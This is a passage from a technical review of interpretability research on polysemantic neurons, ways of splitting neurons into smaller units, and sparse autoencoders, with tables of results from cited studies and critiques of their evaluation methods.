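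The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, divided other researchers. According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's objection about how much remains unexplained does not bear directly on why a particular neuron responds to two things, which experiments can test.

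### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which features share a neuron and what happens when researchers change the network.

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | In a wider layer | With new random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Features that rarely occur together | They move to separate neurons | Similar groupings are likely |
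| Accident of initialization | Any features | Sharing becomes rarer, even though there was already enough room | The groupings change |
| Energy cost | Features whose extremes rarely coincide | They can stay mixed | They can stay mixed |
| Overlooked pattern | Anything that contains the pattern | The pattern may split into narrower versions | The pattern tends to reappear |

Cammarata's experiments on width compared versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for particular kinds. These broader neurons did not combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they should when neurons are scarce. This is evidence against superposition as the main reason that neurons in these image classifiers respond to unrelated things, provided that the judgements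 of what is related are correct.

Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Cammarata found their neurons about as interpretable as those of ordinary models, so this rough comparison gives no sign of the predicted difference.

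The most direct way to test whether a single neuron detects an overlooked pattern is to present that pattern alone. If the cat and car neuron detects a V shape, plain V shapes should activate it, and cats and cars photographed with no V visible should not. Looking at later layers would be less decisive, because a V detector could feed both cat and car neurons, each of which would combine it with other evidence, and superposition would produce similar connections. If recursive generalization is the cause, saved copies of the network from different stages of training should show the neuron's responses spreading from one category to the other through related steps, whereas an accident of initialization could leave it responding weakly to both from the start.

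Researchers could also change the training data so that cats and cars often appear in the same picture. Sharing a neuron would then cause frequent errors, so superposition predicts that training would separate the two features. Training would not need to change a neuron that detects a V shape.

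## Units smaller than a neuron

A neuron that responds to both cats and car fronts may contain two units of representation, one for each. If so, researchers should describe its responses to cats and to car fronts separately. Researchers have tried to divide neurons by the sign of the activation, its size, the context in which it occurs, and individual weights.

### What makes a split real

A neuron outputs one number at a time, even if it responds to many things, and every later layer receives that same number. If its activation is 1 for both a picture of a cat and a picture of a car, later layers cannot distinguish the two from that neuron's output alone.

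The rest of the network can still treat the two cases differently, because other neurons are active too. Suppose neuron A outputs 1 for cats and for cars, neuron B outputs 1 for fur, and neuron C outputs 1 for wheels. Two neurons in the next layer might compute

cat = ReLU(A + B − 1)

car = ReLU(A + C − 1)

In a picture of a cat, A and B are both 1, so the cat neuron outputs 1 and the car neuron outputs 0. Setting A to zero switches off the cat neuron and leaves the car neuron unchanged. In a picture of a car, doing the same switches off the car neuron. A therefore has two uses, and the other active neurons determine which one applies.

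Now suppose that the next layer contains only a neuron that computes ReLU(A). Setting A to zero then has the same effect for both pictures. In this network, A represents "cat or car", even though an observer could sort its activations into two groups. The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps to produce *John* in two unrelated contexts may be a similar case, since it has two kinds of cause but one known effect.

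Researchers can test a proposed split causally by removing the neuron's activation in each of the proposed cases and comparing the downstream effects. If the split is real, the effects should differ between the cases in a way that fits each meaning. The test needs a control, because removing almost any neuron affects different inputs somewhat differently. The proposed split should predict those differences better than an arbitrary division of the same inputs.

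Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, designed a related test of whether a model uses the information a whole neuron carries. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would give the model the text "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the text mentions 2000. If the neuron alone carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Swapping values can't reveal that a neuron represents different things in different contexts. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 for both cats and cars, swapping the two values changes nothing.

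### One description for each neuron

Attempts to split neurons grew out of OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which gave a single description to each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from passages that strongly activated it. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which corresponds to 64 percent of the variance, but the vast majority scored poorly. The project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons, or roughly 5,200, to be interpretable.

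Even a high score could be misleading. Huang and colleagues wrote new sentences to test 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the sentences that matched their descriptions, and only half of the sentences that made a neuron fire matched its description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about the Declaration of Independence.

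The scoring method explains much of this gap. It used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains it, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that the five random passages include one that does.

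The descriptions were even worse at predicting how neurons affect the model's output. Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as those for places, and swapped their activations during tasks such as naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, and far less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer. Testing part of a neuron therefore requires a more sensitive measure than whether the answer changes, such as the shift in next-token probabilities.

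OpenAI acknowledged that its descriptions covered only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

### Splitting by sign

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a single description may have to cover two different sets of inputs. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described the positive and negative sides separately for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They searched a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text for the passages with the most positive and most negative activations. For each side of each neuron, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions. The researchers then used a second model, trained to predict activations from a description, and kept the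 candidate whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations.

For a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 on new passages. Descriptions by a human expert, who could revise them to improve their scores, averaged 0.55. When a general-purpose model made the predictions instead, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The scores therefore depend heavily on which model makes the predictions, although the automatic descriptions scored higher with both models.

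One neuron's activations were most negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound, on the west coast of the United States, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast". These could be two units, one for west and one for east, or a single scale between them. The same question arose with Bird's axis for machines and pets.

Splitting a neuron by the sign of its activation has an advantage over splitting it by context, because the sign is part of the value passed to later layers. A later ReLU neuron whose input weights point along the first neuron's write direction can be active when the first neuron's activation is 3 and output zero when it is −3, without input from other neurons.

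Experiments could test whether later layers treat the two sides separately. The neuron's direct effect on the logits can't settle this, since a neuron that promotes a token at an activation of 3 suppresses it at −3. Researchers could set only the negative activations to zero, then only the positive ones, and see which later neurons change. If different neurons respond to each side, later layers treat the sides separately, but if the same neurons move up and down, the two sides form a single scale. Choi and colleagues score how well a description predicts activations, and they note that their method does not describe how later representations arise from earlier ones.

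Splitting by sign can also miss a distinction between inputs. In the OLMo-7B neuron connected with *again*, for example, inputs that give two positive readings and inputs that give two negative readings both fall on the positive side of the split.

### Splitting by the size of the activation

Weak activations matter because there are so many of them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron. The table shows how much of the total effect came from the top-ranked images, averaged over all neurons.

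| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Images in the top 0.2 percent had nearly eight times the average effect, but they were too few to account for much of the total. The total counts harmful changes as well as helpful ones, so small accidental effects on thousands of images may make weak activations look more important than they are. Even so, a description based on 15 images leaves most of a neuron's influence unexplained.

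A neuron can also activate weakly for different concepts than those that activate it strongly. One ResNet-50 neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng describe such a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, in which a concept with a smaller weight produces a lower activation. The sum predicts the neuron's output across its whole range without assuming that each part of the range is a separate unit.

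Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, make that stronger claim. In language models, they studied the axes of the hidden state just before the last layer, which are axes of the residual stream and not MLP neurons. They recorded each axis's values on labelled texts, such as news stories about business or sport. The values for each topic roughly followed a normal distribution, and on the axes most strongly connected with a topic, the distributions for different topics had different averages. The researchers assigned each topic the range

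average − 2.5 × standard deviation to average + 2.5 × standard deviation

To test the ranges, they tried to make a model fail on one topic without losing accuracy on others. They chose the 30 to 50 percent of axes with the highest activations for that topic and set each to zero only when its value fell within the topic's range. For comparison, they set the same axes to zero on every input. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for news stories in four categories.

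| Model | Target topic, always zero | Target topic, zero within range | Other topics, always zero | Other topics, zero within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2 | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, using the range harmed performance on the target topic nearly as much as not using it, and harmed the other topics and general prediction less. Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range and to 12.8 without it. But the other topics still lost 48 points in Llama, so the ranges were far from separate.

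The ranges are wide, so some overlap is likely. If two topics have the same standard deviation and their averages are one standard deviation apart, 93 percent of the second topic's values fall within the first topic's range. The figure is 69 percent when the averages are two standard deviations apart and 31 percent when they are three apart.

The comparison also favours the ranges because they set the axis to zero on fewer inputs, which usually does less damage. Any rule that intervened less often might therefore do less damage to the other topics, even if the rule were unrelated to meaning. A fairer control would set the axis to zero equally often, on inputs chosen without regard to the range.

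Size resembles sign in that it reaches later layers as part of the number. Three ReLU neurons can even pick out a middle range of an activation a:

ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(a − 2)

This is 1 when a is 1, and 0 when a is 0 or at least 2. A network could therefore use a weak activation for dogs and a strong one for skiing. If it did, raising the activation on a picture of a dog into the skiing range should make the network more likely to give an answer related to snow. If the activation has only one use, raising it should strengthen its existing effect. The experiments by Haider and colleagues in the table remove activations instead of moving them between ranges, so they don't distinguish these possibilities.

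### Splitting by context

Meanings that produce the same activation are the hardest to separate, because only the context differs. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give every neuron five descriptions. They take 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a neuron's average activations and use another network to turn each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning. They group the vectors into five clusters, and a language model describes what the most activating passages in each cluster have in common.

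To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that match it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so a useless description should score about 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, each neuron's best description out of five averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from 2023. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best averaged 0.71, compared with 0.55 for another method that gives one description per neuron.

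Choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even if the descriptions themselves are no better. With ten matching texts and 1,000 random ones, a useless description's score varies by chance by about 0.09 either way, so the best of five would average about 0.61. Both results are higher than that, but the average over all five descriptions was only 0.65 in GPT-2 XL and 0.52 in Llama. Many of the extra meanings in Llama apparently do not describe what activates the neuron.

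Because the number of clusters is fixed, a neuron with one meaning also receives five descriptions. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five are. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the similarity was 0.38 on a scale where 1 means identical, and people who read the same passages rated it 0.40. For a unit whose five descriptions all concerned time, both scores were high. The measure seems to agree with human judgement, though the comparison covered only eight cases and seven people.

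Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of meanings vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of a neuron, then breaks them into separate conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o revises a description of each group up to five times, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations as feedback. The researchers applied this method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models.

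| Model | Average number of meanings | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Revision improved the scores in every layer, but the number of meanings depends on how GPT-4o words its descriptions. For example, the method assigns one Llama neuron three meanings: the town name "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere. The first two are special cases of the third. An earlier method had described the same neuron as responding to certain American cities, often ones with universities. Three descriptions may be more precise than one, but they do not show that the neuron has three units.

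Both methods score a description by whether it predicts activations, so they can show that a neuron fires in several contexts but not that later layers treat those contexts differently. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* shows that a test specific to one context is practical. It removed neurons in GPT-2 that responded to *bank* mainly in its financial sense. Predictions became worse on sentences about financial institutions and stayed the same on sentences about riverbanks. Removing neurons that did not distinguish the two senses had almost no effect on predictions for either kind of sentence.

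That experiment compared groups of neurons that already preferred one sense. To split a single neuron, researchers would need one that responds equally to both senses, and would remove its activation first in financial sentences and then in river sentences. Later layers could treat its activation differently in the two kinds of sentences only if something else in the network distinguished them. Distinguishing them is easiest when the two meanings occur in situations that rarely overlap, an idea developed in one bottom-up model.

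### Single weights as units

A neuron can be divided into its individual weights without first sorting its activations. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters in two small transformers whose training forced about 98 or 99 percent of the weights to zero, and in two ordinary (dense) transformers. They sampled nonzero weights, set each to zero in turn, and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

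They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this repaired is the rule's recovery. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the share repaired the inverse. The rule's score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight increases the model's loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 8, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule could apply to at most half of the text, which excluded rules that succeed by covering nearly everything and limited a random rule's score to about 0.5.

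The researchers chose the best rule on one sample of text and tested it on others. The stricter of their two tests required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
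| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which lies between the results of the two tests. The share also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the rules, but the order of the models stayed the same. In ordinary transformers, almost no single weight had a simple rule that held up, so the result does not carry over to the networks in common use.

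Rules for weights can show detail that a neuron's activation does not. One neuron in the story model seemed to detect verbs of speech such as *said* and *whispered*. It had 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six of these raised the neuron's input sum on verbs of speech, and three lowered it on verbs such as *thought* and *believed*. One lowered it on *would* and *could*, seven responded to punctuation, and the other three had narrower roles. In the code model, a neuron for numbers had separate weights for numbers with one, two and three digits.

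This method comes closer to the causal test than descriptions of activations do, because it measures changes in the model's predictions. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, it establishes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. The original difficulty also remains for input weights, because the neuron sums their contributions before producing its output, so later layers receive no information about which weight caused it to fire. The number neuron may have a separate weight for each length of number, but it still passes on a single activation.

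The connections that leave a neuron could provide better evidence. In the earlier example, A's weight to the cat neuron matters only in pictures of cats, and its weight to the car neuron matters only in pictures of cars. Removing each weight and restoring it under a rule would reveal both uses, even though A's activation is the same in both pictures. In a transformer, a neuron reaches later neurons through the residual stream, so researchers would have to block its contribution to one later neuron at a time. If blocking one path harms predictions in only some of the contexts where the neuron fires, the later layers treat those contexts differently.

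## Learned directions as units

If the superposition hypothesis is right, dividing up neurons one at a time will never produce a full set of units. Researchers therefore try to learn directions across many neurons from the network's activations, mainly with sparse autoencoders.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

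zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of dictionary item i, zᵢ is how strongly the item is active, and b and cᵢ are biases. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. Each dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

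When several explanations fit the activations equally well, the penalty favors the one with the least total activity. In the earlier example of three features in two linear neurons, the activations (1, 0) could come from feature u alone or from s and t together. With directions of length 1, u alone needs a total activity of 1, while s and t need 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. The autoencoder therefore represents the activations with u alone, which is wrong whenever s and t occur together.

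The penalty also makes activations too small. If one item should have an activation of 1, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Later versions control activity differently. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

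A transcoder has the same kind of hidden layer but a different target. It reads the MLP layer's input h and imitates the layer's output:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

L = ‖MLP(h) − b − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

A sparse autoencoder's unit is a direction in one activation space, whereas a transcoder's unit is a step in the computation that detects one direction in a layer's input and adds another to the layer's output.

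The hidden components of both are neurons, with wᵢ as the read direction and dᵢ as the write direction. There are far more of them than of the network's own neurons, and each is active far less often. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer with 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. These extra neurons are not part of the original network, whose later layers receive x rather than z. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the items correspond to anything the network uses.

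### Comparisons with ordinary neurons

Bricken and colleagues made the first detailed comparison, using a one-layer transformer and a dictionary of 4,096 items. One of the researchers scored 162 neurons and dictionary items, without knowing which were which, for how well an explanation fitted their activations and effects. The scoring covered the whole range of activation, not just the top. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for items. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of what activated a neuron or item to judge which tokens that neuron or item promoted. The model was right 74 percent of the time for items and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

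One learned direction responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the direction. The share was 98 percent at high activations and 25 percent at the lowest. Removing the direction made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No neuron was equivalent to it, and the neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of foreign languages.

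This was a very small model, and a member of the team did the rating. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study with 481 online participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or learned direction and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

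The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. The factorisation approximates a table of activations A as ZDᵀ, where D holds the directions, Z holds their strengths, and neither has negative entries. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

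| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If a neuron's top images all show fish and the contrasting images show dogs, participants can choose the fish without noticing what the neuron detects. The second experiment mostly removed this shortcut, and the advantage of the learned directions grew. Directions from deeper layers were easier to recognise, while neurons showed no reliable trend with depth. The network's decisions were about as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons, so a difference in importance to the network does not explain why the directions were clearer.

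The advantage is real but modest, since people also did well with neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because the researchers chose each one as the most common of ten patterns but did not select the neurons. The method also learned a separate small dictionary for each neuron, so the study does not show that one dictionary for a whole layer would do as well.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared activations on labelled text, such as news stories in four categories. For each neuron or item, they estimated the distribution fᵢ of its activations for each of k concepts and measured how far apart the distributions were:

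D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

H is entropy and M is the average of the k distributions. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, average D was higher on all five datasets with a dictionary of about 65,000 items than with the model's own axes. The largest increase was on news stories, from 0.37 to 0.71, and the smallest was on emotions, from 0.32 to 0.45.

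Researchers also tried to make the model fail on one concept while leaving the others intact. Their method estimates the probability π that an activation came from the target concept and multiplies the activation by 1 − π. If an activation is three times as likely under "sport" as under all the other concepts combined, π is 0.75 and only a quarter of the activation remains. This worked more selectively on dictionary items than on the model's own axes in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting activations to zero worked better on dictionary items in only 19 of 40, so the benefit depends on how researchers intervene.

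This study uses "neurons" to mean axes of the hidden state, which are an easier baseline to beat than MLP neurons. Its measure also gives a score of 1 to any item that activates for only one concept, which can happen by chance when the item rarely fires.

### How items change as the dictionary grows

Dictionary items are easier to interpret than neurons, but that does not make them the network's own units. If they were, a larger dictionary should keep the units already found and add missing ones. Bricken and colleagues found instead that items split as the dictionary grew. A dictionary with 512 items had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 items had three, including separate ones for letters and digits, and larger dictionaries had more. The researchers conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarise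 it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They added items from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Some items made the smaller dictionary more accurate because they supplied information it lacked. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 items had nothing similar. Other items made the smaller dictionary less accurate because they were new versions of information it already represented, which was then counted twice.

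Some of the new versions combined several older items. To break these down, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, with a dictionary of only 2,304 items, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item from five options 73 percent of the time. The breakdown is far from exact, since the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, but the larger dictionary's items are clearly not all basic.

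The training objective penalises total activity, which favours dictionary items that stand for combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, with colour and shape along perpendicular directions. Six items, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to represent every pairing, but a blue square then activates two of them, for a total activity of 2. A single "blue square" item pointing halfway between the blue and square directions needs an activity of only 1.41. A large dictionary can therefore lower the penalty by learning all nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

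The sparsity penalty also explains absorption, in which an item for a general concept stays off in some specific cases because a narrower item covers them. If the activation for a dog is the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, one item that writes both incurs a smaller penalty than two separate items. The "animal" item then fires for cats and horses but not for dogs, so anyone who uses it to find animals will miss the dogs, even though the network may still represent dogs as animals.

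Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a further pattern they call sharding, in which two items write nearly the same direction but respond in different contexts. In a dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M, one item fired on *the* and another on possessive words such as *whose*. Their write directions had a cosine of 0.74, and their read directions only 0.21. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Even so, adding either write direction to the model changed its predictions in similar ways. The two items are nearly the same unit if a unit is defined by its write direction alone, but different units if it is defined by both its read and write directions.

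Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 autoencoders and found that such duplication was most common among the items that contribute most to the total activity. Descriptions of these items were also slightly worse at predicting their activation. When a language model used a description to rank three passages by activation, it got the order exactly right 61.8 percent of the time for the top quarter of items and 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap is small, but an average over all items gives too little weight to those that contribute most.

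### What a dictionary leaves out

No dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly. Researchers measure the effect of the error by replacing x with x̂ and running the rest of the network. With Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, this preserved 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Leask and colleagues measured the effect for a series of GPT-2 dictionaries, on a scale where replacing the activations with their average is 0 percent and the original model is 100 percent.

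| Items in the dictionary | Average number active | Squared error | Performance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 96.7% |

The first fourfold increase in size removed about half of the remaining loss, but the last removed only about a fifth. The scale also makes losses look small, because it compares them with the effect of averaging the residual stream at a layer, which removes nearly everything the model has computed so far. A 3 percent loss on this scale could still mean that many rare but important features are missing.

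An autoencoder can also rebuild activations accurately without learning the correct items. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the right number of items and the right level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

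When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 directions and BatchTopK recovered three. TopK's result shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions. BatchTopK learned a different dictionary that still explained about two thirds of the variance.

Dictionaries can also differ between training runs on the same activations, and Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting weights among the method's known problems. But some items recur. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different starting weights and found an item for Arabic script whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the matching item from the first transformer. An item that recurs is a better candidate for a unit than one that appears in only one run, though the training data might explain why it recurs.

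A dictionary of single directions also fits some representations badly. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that a group of GPT-2 dictionary items together represent the days of the week as a circle. If Monday lies at (1, 0) and each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, Tuesday lies at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. An autoencoder could learn a separate item for each day and rebuild every point exactly, but the seven items would not show that moving forward one day is the same turn from any starting day. That rule describes the whole plane, so if later layers use it, the unit has two dimensions.

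### Random dictionaries and random networks

If the standard tests show that an autoencoder has found real units, an autoencoder that learned very little should fail them. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted types on activations, including those of Gemma-2-2B. One had fixed random write directions, another had fixed random read directions, and the third had write directions that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted activations, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing specific facts.

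These tests evidently cannot validate a dictionary. However, the third restriction is looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature's direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An autoencoder of this type could therefore learn a good deal about the network while staying close to its starting point, so fixed random directions are a stricter comparison.

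In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 learned directions from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which tokens activated that direction. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random networks. The scores fell to near chance only when every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

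An untrained network with random weights still turns each word into a consistent pattern, so its dictionary can contain items for particular words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each item and found that items became less tied to particular tokens in the deeper layers of trained models, but not of random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that a version of their small transformer with shuffled weights produced many items for single tokens and few others that made sense. Trained networks do contain structure that random ones lack, but a high average score for descriptions is not evidence of that structure.

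### What an item does

Describing a feature by the text that activates it leaves out the feature's effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the weights and treat each feature as a read direction and a write direction. They find which output tokens the write direction promotes, as researchers do for neurons. They also multiply the read direction by the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens would activate the feature. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest.

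About a quarter of items in two Gemma-2 models were semantic by the output test, mostly in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no items in the first layers were semantic by the same test, but more than half in the last layers were. By the input test, the share was high in Llama's early layers and almost zero after the first third of the network. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, while Llama uses separate matrices. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that the researchers set at the median of one layer.

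Many of the other items affect attention. Liu and Deng calculated how each write direction would change what the next layer's attention heads look for and find. In Gemma, the number of items with specialised attention roles rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, didn't show the pattern.

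The researchers then removed single items on the text that activated them most. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing a semantic item changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable item did. Removing an item with a predicted attention role also changed the relevant attention far more than removing a control did. So the weights can be used to identify effects that a description of activating text would miss. But any vector that points towards a token's unembedding changes that token's score, whether or not the network uses the vector as a unit. The experiment therefore confirms what a direction does when it is present, but not whether the network's activations divide into those directions.

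### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that networks represent some things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much bolder claim that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of dictionary items would describe the whole model. Any plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one depends on this hypothesis.

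One objection is that what counts as a single meaning is not well defined. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and nothing about the concept settles which. A dictionary can always be made more detailed, until it has one item for every training example and explains nothing. Another objection is that some internal variables have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out the counter's purpose from the inputs that change it without knowing the program.

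A deeper objection is that a system can have knowledge that no single part of it represents. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favours it. The program stores the choice, but the reason for it is spread over the whole search. Even where a direction exists, finding it may not explain how the network computes what it represents. For example, a direction for Arabic script shows where the network records that a text is Arabic, but not how it identifies the text as Arabic.

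Defenders of the claim that networks compute entirely with directions can drop the requirement that people understand every direction. The claim would then survive the objection, but people could no longer check the list of directions. The claim would also be harder to test, because a direction that makes no sense could be either an autoencoder error or a real unit with no human description. Another reply is that each later neuron takes a dot product of its inputs and its weights, so its activation depends on a direction in the input. This is a good reason to expect directions to matter at those points in the network, but it doesn't show that each direction has a single meaning or that other structures are unimportant.

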